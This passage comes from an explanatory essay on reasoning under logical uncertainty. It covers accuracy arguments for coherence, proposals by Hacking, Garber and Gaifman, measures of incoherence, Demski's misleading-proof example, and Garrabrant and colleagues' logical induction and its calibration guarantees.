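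The usual reason for rejecting cubed errors is that they are not strictly proper, because someone with credence 1/3 in a statement would expect the lowest penalty from reporting 0.41. But that expectation weights the two outcomes by 1/3 and 2/3, which already add up to 1. A reasoner who gave 0.6 to both A and not-A, and used those numbers as weights, would get the lowest weighted Brier score by reporting 0.5 for each. Norton takes this reward for misreporting as a sign that the rule already favors probabilities. Any valid proof that credences must be probabilities needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so Norton expects attempts to justify the rule independently to fail.

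Joyce had already offered a defense in 2009. Someone who knows that a lottery has three equally likely outcomes ought to give each a credence of 1/3. A measure of accuracy cannot be right if it rates 0.41 for each as better whatever happens, and this rules out cubing the errors. Norton could object that this argument also starts from probabilities. It does, but it assumes only that coherent credences are sometimes the right ones to have, and it concludes that incoherent ones never are. Joyce's premise is therefore easier to accept on its own than his conclusion, though someone determined to reject the conclusion can still reject the premise.

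Anyone who knows that a scorer will use the Brier score can ignore this dispute, because 0.52 is worse than 0.50 on that score, whatever the justification for squaring the errors.

### One possible case for each theorem

The theorem compares credences across all possible cases, but we have not yet specified which cases are possible. There are two for whether it will rain tomorrow. If the possible cases are the logically possible ones, there is only one for whether 1,006,441 is prime, because the number is prime in all of them. A credence of 0.5 then receives a penalty of 0.25, and a credence of 1 receives none. A weighted average of a single truth value is that truth value, so the only coherent credence is 1.

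The same reasoning applies to every theorem, so the accuracy argument leads to logical omniscience. The mathematician who gave 1,006,441 a 27% chance of being prime, after checking that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, is incoherent in the same sense as the person who gave probability 0.6 to both A and not-A.

The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can find a better pair by simple arithmetic, without learning anything about A, but the mathematician with 0.27 can find the better credence only by doing the remaining divisions. Telling the mathematician to move to the nearest coherent credence amounts to telling them to find out whether the number is prime.

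Diligence is not enough to meet this standard either. Logicians have proved that no computer program can sort the statements of arithmetic into two lists, with every provable statement on one and every refutable statement on the other. Any program that assigns credences to all of these statements must therefore give some theorem less than 1 or some refutable statement more than 0. On this reading of "possible", the accuracy argument counts against every reasoner anyone could build, so it cannot be used to distinguish careful reasoners from careless ones.

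### Cases that a person has not ruled out

Hacking avoided the demand for certainty about every theorem by changing which cases count as possible. He calls a case personally possible for someone until that person has ruled it out by observation, calculation or following a proof. For someone who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes, a case in which there are finitely many may still be personally possible.

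Pettigrew argues that the accuracy argument supports only this weaker standard. The argument rests on the principle that choosing one option is irrational if another is better in every case. If the only relevant case were the actual one, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses the best choice with the rational choice. The person making the bet cannot see that it will lose, even if a better-informed observer can. Someone who has not done the divisions is in the same position. A choice is irrational when the chooser could see, from his or her own position, that another option is better in every case still open.

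How much this permits depends on what the person has noticed. Suppose someone gives credence 0.3 to the statement that a large number n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 0.2 to the statement that it leaves remainder 3. A third statement says that n is odd. If the person has never thought about how the three statements are related, all eight combinations of true and false are open, and any credence that n is odd is allowed, even 0.1. Once the person notices that the odd numbers are exactly those that leave remainder 1 or 3, that credence must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Once they also notice that a number can't leave both remainders, it must be exactly 0.5. Each discovery rules out some of the eight combinations and so adds a constraint that the ordinary probability axioms impose from the start.

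Williams's *Rational Illogicality* develops a related standard that gives logic no special role. This standard can apply to people who doubt a logical principle, for instance whether "L or not L" holds when L is the sentence "L is not true".

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worried that rules of this kind are empty, because for any theorem there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that no theorem has to be certain for everyone, but each person is still bound by what they have worked out. For example, a logic teacher who has proved a formula many times breaks the rule if her credence in it slips to 0.5.

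A harder problem is that a person can escape nearly all the constraints by not thinking. Pettigrew answers with I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.6 in a lemma that would save ten days if true and waste twenty if false. Relying on it unchecked has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 days, so it would be better not to use it. Checking it first and using it only if it is true has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 days. If the check takes an afternoon, it is irrational to skip it. Every such check would be worthwhile for a reasoner who could think instantly and without effort, which explains why certainty about all theorems can look like an ideal even though nobody can reasonably be required to achieve it.

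This answers the lazy reasoner better than the overconfident one, because the value of checking depends on the reasoner's existing credences. Someone who was 99.9% sure of the same lemma would expect checking to save only 0.02 days, or about half an hour, even if the lemma were in fact false.

### Entailment as one more statement

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* approaches the problem through an example from physics. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the connection as soon as the theory was written down, so discovering it later could not have raised that physicist's confidence. Einstein's confidence did rise, and what he had learned was a logical connection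 between the theory and the known anomaly. Garber adds that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber's remedy is to define credences only over the statements that matter for the problem at hand, and to include "H entails E" among them as a single unit. The calculation ignores the inner structure of that statement, so it can be true in some cases and false in others. Suppose a physicist is certain of the evidence E and spreads the weight like this:

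| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The physicist's credence in H is 0.3. A proof that H entails E leaves only the first column, and the credence in H rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

For "entails" to mean anything, some constraint has to connect "A entails B" with A and B. Garber requires the reasoner to give probability 0 to cases in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. He proves that coherent credences can meet this condition and still give every statement of the form "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except the claim that a tautology entails a contradiction, which must get 0.

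The condition does constrain credences in related statements. Suppose a mathematician gives 0.9 to a lemma, 0.9 to the claim that the lemma entails a theorem, and 0.5 to the theorem. The lemma and the entailment must then have a joint probability of at least 0.8, so the theorem should get at least 0.8. The accuracy argument also applies, because the mathematician can improve the total Brier score without knowing whether any of the three statements is true. Replacing the credences with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 lowers it by at least 0.03 in each of the seven permitted combinations of truth values. If all three statements are true, for example, it falls from 0.27 to 0.24.

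In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that Garber's approach and its successors have serious internal difficulties, and that classical probability theory can handle old evidence on its own. If Howson is right, Einstein's case gives less reason to weaken coherence, but mathematicians who are unsure of a theorem would still lack a standard they can meet.

Garber's standard still requires certainty in every formula that is true on every row of its truth table. Pettigrew's first-year logic student, who is halfway through the table for such a formula and not yet certain of it, violates the standard. A formula with 100 letters has a table of about 10^30 rows, too many for anyone to write out.

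Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal limits the inferences as well. The reasoner works with restricted sets of sentences and deductive steps, and must obey the probability axioms only for logical relations that those steps can establish. Two logically equivalent sentences can therefore have different credences if the permitted steps don't prove them equivalent. For example, a reasoner might have to give "7 divides n" and "n is a prime above 7" credences that sum to at most 1, without having to know the result of dividing n by 7.

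These proposals give different verdicts on the mathematician with the lemma. Garber's condition excludes the credences 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for everyone. Gaifman's excludes them if the set contains the three statements and the step that connects them. Hacking's excludes them only for someone who has grasped that step. Hacking's condition is the most realistic because it depends on what a person has already worked out, but this also makes it the hardest for an outside judge to apply, since the judge would need to know what that was.

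### How incoherent a reasoner is

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, prefer to keep the classical standard, admit that uncertainty about theorems violates it, and measure by how much. They object that the weakened rules of Garber and Gaifman are still too strict, because the limits of a person's actual thinking need not match the limits set by the rules. They also object that none of the alternatives came with a theory of how the reasoner should use such credences to make decisions, and they ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent in Hacking's version.

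The 100-letter truth table supports the complaint that coherence is too strict. Pettigrew's use of Good's theorem, published a year after their work, partly answers the complaint about decisions. On Hacking's account, the distinction between coherent and incoherent credences survives for a reasoner who has noticed a few logical connections, but every set of credences counts as coherent for a reasoner who has noticed none.

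Their measure divides a reasoner's guaranteed loss by the total the reasoner could have lost on the same bets taken one at a time. The person with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A pays 1.20 for two tickets and gets back 1, for a certain loss of 0.20. Taken separately, the tickets could have lost 0.60 each, or 1.20 in total, so the rate of loss is 0.20/1.20, or 1/6. In general, if credences in exclusive and exhaustive statements add up to q > 1, the rate is (q − 1)/q. For credences of 0.51 and 0.51, it is about 0.02.

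This measure gives small errors a small rate of loss. Three credences of 1/3, each rounded to 0.33, add up to 0.99. They are strictly incoherent, but the rate of loss is only about 0.005. Rounding to ten decimal places instead makes it about a hundred million times smaller. A standard that only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent would label both sets incoherent, with no difference in degree.

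The measure needs a change for a single theorem because it gives every credence below 1 the same rate. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a theorem would sell a ticket on it for 0.70 and then have to pay out 1. The certain loss is 0.30, which is also the most the seller could have lost, so the rate is 1. At a credence of 0.999 the loss is only 0.001, but the rate is still 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the stake of the bet, which gives 0.3 and 0.001. On this version, the incoherence of a credence in a mathematical statement is its distance from the truth value.

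That distance can describe how far a reasoner is from the classical ideal, but it shouldn't be used to score people, since it does not reward honest reporting. It also can't be calculated for an open conjecture, so for single statements coherence loses its advantage over scoring, which was that one could check it before knowing the answer.

The measure is useful for describing how a reasoner can learn from calculation. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a person knows that pi begins 3.14159 but doesn't know that the next digit is 2. The person draws random points in a circle and records how many land in an inscribed square. The long-run share is 2/π, about 0.6366. The person starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is incoherent because 2/π is a constant, and updates by Bayes' rule after drawing points. With probability 1, the incoherence shrinks towards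 zero as the sample grows. In their illustration, after 10^16 points the person has more than 99.9% credence that the share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990, and any share in that range implies that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

The example shows that Bayes' rule can be worth following even when the starting probabilities are incoherent, though nobody would compute pi this way. The rule works here because random points are ordinary statistical evidence about the value of pi. Most mathematical evidence is of another kind, such as a proof that one statement implies another.

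### Misleading a reasoner with true proofs

Pettigrew extends the accuracy argument to updating on proofs. The reasoner spreads weight over the open cases, deletes those that a proof rules out, and scales up the rest in proportion. Any plan that cannot be described this way can be dominated, just as incoherent credences can. In his example, the weights are 2/12 on A and B both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither, so the credence in A is 0.25. If the reasoner learns that A and B are not both true, the first case is deleted and the credence in A falls to 0.1.

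A valid proof can thus lower the credence in a true statement. The AI researcher Abram Demski showed in 2016 that someone who chooses which proofs to show a coherent reasoner can exploit this to drive its credences up and down as often as they like, without showing it anything false. A coherent reasoner here is one that obeys the probability axioms for "not", "and" and "or", which a computer program can do, and updates on each theorem it sees.

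Suppose the reasoner gives 0.5 to A and to each of many other statements, and treats them all as independent. Suppose also that all of these statements, including A, are theorems. A teacher proves that A implies one of the others, B. This rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had a weight of 0.25, so the credence in A drops to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Next the teacher proves that not-A implies another of the statements, C. This halves the weight on not-A, and the credence in A returns to 0.5. If the teacher instead gave ten proofs of the first kind, each with a new statement in place of B, the credence in A would fall below 0.001, although A is a theorem and everything the teacher proved was correct.

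If the axioms do not refute A, the teacher can halve the weight on it by using a statement that follows from A and the axioms but that the reasoner, supposing A, gives at most 0.5. Such a statement always exists, because otherwise the reasoner's credences, supposing A, would be above 0.5 for everything that follows from A and below 0.5 for everything that A refutes, and no program can sort statements that way. The teacher can push the credence back up by doing the same with not-A, so if the axioms neither prove nor refute A, the swings can go on forever.

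The reasoner in this example takes account of each theorem but not of how the teacher selected it. In 2018 Demski described a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that accounts for this selection by modeling where theorems come from. A reasoner with this prior assumes that statements are drawn one at a time with fixed probabilities, and that a statement is discarded if elementary logic shows that it contradicts the earlier ones. It treats each theorem it sees as the next draw, and its credence in A is the probability that A is eventually drawn.

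Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of being A and a 1% chance of being not-A. As long as the earlier draws do not contradict A, the next one has at least a 1% chance of being A, so the credence in A can't fall below 0.01. For the same reason, it can't rise above 0.99 as long as the earlier draws do not contradict not-A. The credences also converge as more theorems arrive, so no teacher can make them oscillate forever.

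This improvement has modest practical value. The chances of infinitely many statements must add up to 1, so nearly all of them are tiny, and a guarantee that a credence will stay above 10^−30 is of little use. A teacher could still mislead the reasoner badly for a long time. Eisenstat's prior also treats theorems as arriving at random, although mathematicians choose what to prove.

### Coherent credences without information

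A reasoner can be coherent and know nothing, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The ten numbers between 211 and 287 that a reasoner judged at a glance show how little coherence excludes. The reasoner's mean Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving 0.5 to all ten. Reversing every credence, so that 0.1 became 0.9 and 0.8 became 0.2, would have scored 0.49.

For someone who has not yet done any of the divisions, all three sets of credences are coherent in Hacking's sense, as long as the credences in "prime" and "composite" add up to 1 for each number. No other set of credences dominates any of them, and no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from them without first working out which numbers are prime. All three fail the classical standard, which requires certainty in the correct answer for all ten numbers.

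A standard can rate 0.21 as better than 0.49 before anyone does the divisions only if it measures whether the reasoner has learned the available patterns, such as the rarity of primes among numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that learns such patterns and predicts which statements are true, often long before it has the resources to check them.

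## Logical induction: credences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit

The sure-loss argument for coherence is too strict for theorems because it puts no limit on what the bookmaker knows. Only a bookmaker who already knows a theorem can deliberately profit from someone who is less than certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only betting strategies that a computer can run in a reasonable time. Credences pass their test if no such strategy makes unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount.

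The test applies to a reasoner who revises credences over time, not to a single list of credences. Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's credence in that sentence, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

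### Theorems, prices and traders

A separate procedure, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process, adds finitely many theorems to a list each day and never removes any. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner can read the list but should ideally assign good probabilities to sentences long before they appear on it.

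A trader is a strategy that places an order each day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The strategy for day n must be computable in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

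In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader who understands simple arithmetic and has some doubts about the conjecture buys four shares in the first sentence, sells three in the second and sells one in the third. The net cost is $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47.

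Before anyone has settled the conjecture, the theory values such holdings under every possible assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences. An assignment is possible if the released theorems do not rule it out by the elementary logic of "not", "and" and "or". Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list, the trader's holdings have a net value of $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false. Both values remain possible until the list settles the conjecture.

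A trader exploits the prices if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the lowest possible value of the holdings is −$4.50, on day 9. By day 1,000 the shares are worth $500 more than they cost, and the profit keeps growing. A reasoner who raised the price to $1 on day 11 would lose only $5, which the criterion allows.

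The lower limit matters because any trader can get a chance at unlimited profit by risking unlimited losses. For example, a trader who buys a share every day in a sentence that the axioms never settle doesn't count as exploiting the market, because the trader's possible losses keep growing along with the possible gains.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

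### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices for any deductive process. The program works out each day's orders in advance and chooses prices at which those orders make almost no profit.

This is easy with one trader and one sentence. Suppose the trader buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, so it buys one share at 50 cents and sells one at 70 cents. It doesn't trade at 60 cents, so the program sets that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the program charges $1, so the shares can't make a profit.

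With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Every price can be adjusted at once by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences are true. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

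This works for one trader, but the program has to resist all of them, so it combines them into one large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. The program numbers the efficient traders and makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget. It scales down or cancels a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. Trader k joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b dollars trades at 2^−(k+b) of its normal size. In a comment below Yuan's essay, Oscar Cunningham describes the result as a super-bookie, which a computer can simulate, though not efficiently.

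The program then sets prices that keep the firm's total gain over all days below $1. If an efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its budgeted copies could too. The rest of the firm can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's possible profits would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no such trader exists.

The same figures give a limit on what each trader can earn. A copy of trader k with budget b earns less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, because the firm would otherwise gain more than $1. For the tenth trader with a budget of $10, the limit is about $3.1 million. If that trader made ten cents on each trade, the proof would allow about 31 million mispriced trades. For the thousandth trader, the limit has more than 300 digits. Actual losses might be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

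### Patterns, limits and random-looking digits

The main guarantees follow from the criterion, so they hold for every logical inductor. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit the prices if the guarantee failed.

Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the inductor's price for φₙ on day n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

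For example, suppose a slow computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every whole number n, but the axioms do not prove that it always does. The nth sentence states that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program proves this sentence, but the proof might not appear on the list until day 2ⁿ. For all large enough n, the inductor still gives the nth sentence a credence above 0.99 by day n. Otherwise a trader could buy a share below 99 cents, wait for the proof, collect more than a cent of profit and keep doing this with later sentences forever.

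Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas faster than Hardy could prove them, but after enough of them turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one.

The inductor also learns how sentences are related. In the same example, its credences in "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if it cannot determine which is true. Its credences are therefore partly coherent, without it having to be certain of every theorem.

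A logical inductor's credences become fully coherent only in the limit. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at, say, 40 cents and selling it at 60. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms, and they are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every disprovable sentence. A teacher who releases true theorems by a computable rule can mislead an inductor for a while, but can't keep its credences swinging forever, which Demski's teacher could do to an ordinary coherent reasoner.

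If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof that the limit is above 0 uses a trader that buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on as the price falls, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price fell all the way to 0, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that could still be true.

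Many sequences contain both true and false sentences in no detectable order. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), an earlier paper by Garrabrant and several co-authors, proposes a minimum standard for such cases. Its example is a sequence whose nth statement is that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1. Here ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. One arrow gives 3³ = 27, two give 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and three give a tower of powers containing that many 3s.

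Nobody can calculate these first digits beyond the first few cases. But according to Benford's law, which describes numbers spread over many orders of magnitude, the share that begin with 1 is log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%. On a logarithmic scale, this is the fraction of the distance from 1 to 10 that lies between 1 and 2. A method passes the Benford test if its credences converge to this value as n grows. The generalized test covers any similar sequence that looks like independent tosses of a biased coin, and the paper gives an algorithm that passes it.

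Logical inductors have a related guarantee. Suppose every sentence in an efficiently generated sequence is provable or refutable. Suppose also that the long-run share of theorems is p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, including rules that use the inductor's own prices. Then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. (The formal definition also allows a rule to select sentences partially, by giving them weights between 0 and 1.)

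Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to pi by choosing digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its fourth value is already too large to write out. The nth sentence states that the nth of these digits is a 7. If no efficient rule can pick out places where 7 is unusually common or rare, the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 10%. The theorem does not show that pi meets this condition. After the list settles a sentence, the inductor's credence in it moves to 0 or 1.

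The guarantee holds even if true sentences take much longer to settle than false ones. In this market, a share that pays out after a million days is worth as much as one that pays out tomorrow, so the reasoner has no lasting reason to move away from p. This advantage depends on the theory having no time limit. Scoring only the statements settled by a deadline rewards a reporter who adjusts for such differences in timing.

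### A billion correlated sentences

A reasoner with these guarantees can still have a very poor calibration record. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a cluster state that the same remote digit of pi is even, and each cluster uses a different digit. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every sentence 50%.

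The tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, while the first nine contain 111,111,111 between them. If the tenth digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, although the reasoner assigned each a probability of 50%. If the eleventh digit is then odd, at most 10% of the sentences so far are true. The reasoner's mean Brier score stays at 0.25, but the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition is at least 0.16 after each of these two clusters.

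A scorer who treated the sentences as separate tests would have more than eleven billion results and would be sure that something was wrong, even though the reasoner has faced only eleven unpredictable digits. This error in counting the evidence gets worse as more sentences of this kind are added.

One natural repair is to check credences that take earlier outcomes into account. After learning whether one sentence in a cluster is true, for instance, a reasoner should give the others credence 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that people usually want unconditional credences. Computing one for the nth sentence from conditional credences would require combining up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories of the first n − 1 sentences, and small errors in so many terms could ruin the answer.

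*Logical Induction* instead proves a weaker result called recurring calibration. It applies to any efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ that the axioms prove or disprove, and any two numbers a < b, such as 0.79 and 0.81. The result concerns the running share of true sentences among those φₙ whose price Pₙ(φₙ) on day n lies between a and b. If this share converges, its limit lies between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it keeps coming back arbitrarily close to some value in that range. The formal version gives less weight to prices very close to a or b, and requires the weights to add up to infinity.

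For a well-behaved sequence, this is ordinary calibration in the long run, but it means very little for the clusters. A running share that swings from 90% down to 10% has to pass 50% on the way, and these brief crossings are enough to satisfy the theorem, even if the record looks poorly calibrated on almost every day.

A reasoner can also be calibrated and still miss a pattern. Suppose that in a sequence of sentences, all the even-numbered ones are true and 40% of the odd-numbered ones are true. A reasoner who assigns probability 0.7 to every sentence is calibrated, because 70% of the sentences are true. Uninformed forecasters can pass calibration tests in other ways too.

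Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a result about bias. Choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each sentence by an efficient rule, which may depend continuously on the prices so far, and make sure that the weights add up to infinity. Let yᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. The bias after n days is

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from 1 to n. For a logical inductor, the bias keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The reasoner who always answers 0.7 fails this test. With a weight of 1 on the even-numbered sentences and 0 on the rest, the bias is always −0.3.

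To guarantee that the bias converges to 0, the rule must pick sentences far enough apart that an efficient computation can settle each one, and so provide feedback, before the day of the next. For the clusters, the rule must pick a sentence, wait long enough to compute its digit, and then pick another from a later cluster. On such a selection, an inductor's bias converges to 0 even if the share of true sentences in the whole sequence never converges.

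Long delays cause the same difficulty for learning. A forecaster may have to make a billion predictions before finding out whether the first was right, and later waits may be even longer. If all billion turn out to depend on the same digit, the forecaster should learn about as much from them as from a single coin toss. Three members of the group studied such problems in a 2016 paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which Garrabrant and colleagues cite for the reasoning behind their own solution.

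They solve this by testing for randomness only with patient selections, which put no more than a fixed total weight on the sentences between any day n and a much later day f(n). This prevents a billion copies of one digit from counting as a billion pieces of evidence. If the digits really are unpredictable, the clusters look like tosses of a fair coin by this standard, and the inductor's credences converge to 50%. That is the sensible answer, even though the inductor's simple calibration record still looks terrible.

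### What traders detect and average scores miss

Traders can profit from inconsistent credences even in sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose a share pays $1 if its sentence is true, φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares in each, for $5 in total. The deductive process then proves "φ or ψ", although the axioms settle neither sentence alone. At least one of the two is true in every case the proof leaves open, so the shares are worth at least $10. A scorer who waited for either sentence to be settled could never score these credences.

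If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without knowing what either is about. A trader can contribute a single correction like this and have no opinion on anything else, whereas the usual ways of combining expert forecasts require each expert to predict outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between the two approaches.

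Traders can also reveal a missed pattern in sentences that do get settled. The reasoner who gave 0.7 to every sentence in the even-and-odd example has a mean Brier score of 0.21. Giving 1 to the even-numbered sentences and 0.4 to the others would lower it to 0.12. But the score of 0.21 alone doesn't show whether the sentences were hard to predict or the reasoner overlooked something. A trader who buys only the even-numbered sentences makes 30 cents on each, which reveals the overlooked pattern. A scorer could also find it by scoring the two halves separately, but would first have to think of dividing the sentences that way. The criterion covers every division that an efficient rule can make.

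An average score can compare two reasoners after only a hundred statements. No finite record can show whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, because the criterion depends on what happens over infinitely many days. A practical compromise would be to let a fixed set of simple strategies bet against each reasoner with limited budgets, and report how much the strategies win. This would lose the theoretical guarantee but would measure mistakes that an average score hides.

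### Why the guarantees do not reach a single conjecture

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to zero on day 23, or on each of the first million days, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. The criterion therefore allows any credence in Goldbach's conjecture on a given day, and two logical inductors can assign it credences of 0 and 1 on the same day.

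No program can calculate in general how long one has to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could give, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence was a theorem, the proof would turn up. If it wasn't, its limiting price would be below 1, so the price would eventually be too low for a theorem. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist. This is true for every logical inductor, so a faster algorithm would not help.

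The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, since it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for suitable prices by brute force. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs. Even someone who could run the algorithm would have trouble learning from its answers, because it updates its credences in a way that is not very transparent, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

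Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out that method exactly, but combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They suggest trying something similar with a small set of fast traders in a limited area of mathematics, and say that only experiments can show whether it would work. The comparison is a good reason to run such experiments, but it doesn't show how much to trust a particular credence in the meantime.

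David Corfield raises a different objection in a comment on Yuan's essay. He says that nobody can direct the algorithm to work on a chosen conjecture, so it seems to offer little insight into what gives mathematicians good reasons to believe one. He quotes John Morgan, who says experts had no agreed view on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that both were true. Corfield argues that much of this kind of reasoning depends on noticing analogies.

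Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, answered that an inductor learns any analogy that appears as a correlation between two efficiently generated sequences of statements. He added that if mathematicians have an efficient mental procedure for guessing well, a trader can use it too, so the inductor's credences must eventually become at least as accurate as their guesses. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies can be written as two matching sequences. Benson-Tilsen's second point is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to write the analogy down. But it concerns a guessing procedure's accuracy over an infinite sequence of statements, and Morgan's example is about a single conjecture.

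### From credences to decisions

The later *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) requires only that an agent learn to make good choices, not that it assign a credence to every sentence. Each day, the agent chooses among a few options and estimates the reward it will receive. It then sees only the reward of the option it chose. The agent compares itself with a large set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward.

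Their criterion requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

Suppose the agent can choose on day t between a fixed payment of xₜ dollars and a bet that pays $1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly xₜ. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 50 cents. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 50 cents on average, so tests will not discredit this hypothesis either. The agent's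 estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of xₜ and 50 cents. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much, which requires taking the bet when xₜ is below 50 cents and the payment when it is above, on all but a vanishing share of days.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total paid out per day shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity, so even one with a bad record gets further chances.

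This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If each of them takes at most about t² steps on day t, the agent can run in t² steps times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that meets the criterion for all hypotheses within a time limit can't stay within that limit. These results concern growth rates, so they don't show that the agent would be fast in practice.

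The guarantees again hold only in the long run, and the agent need not treat the digits of pi as even bets at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. They note that their agent's estimates need not be coherent as probabilities, and leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion could ensure the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

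## Average accuracy within a computing budget

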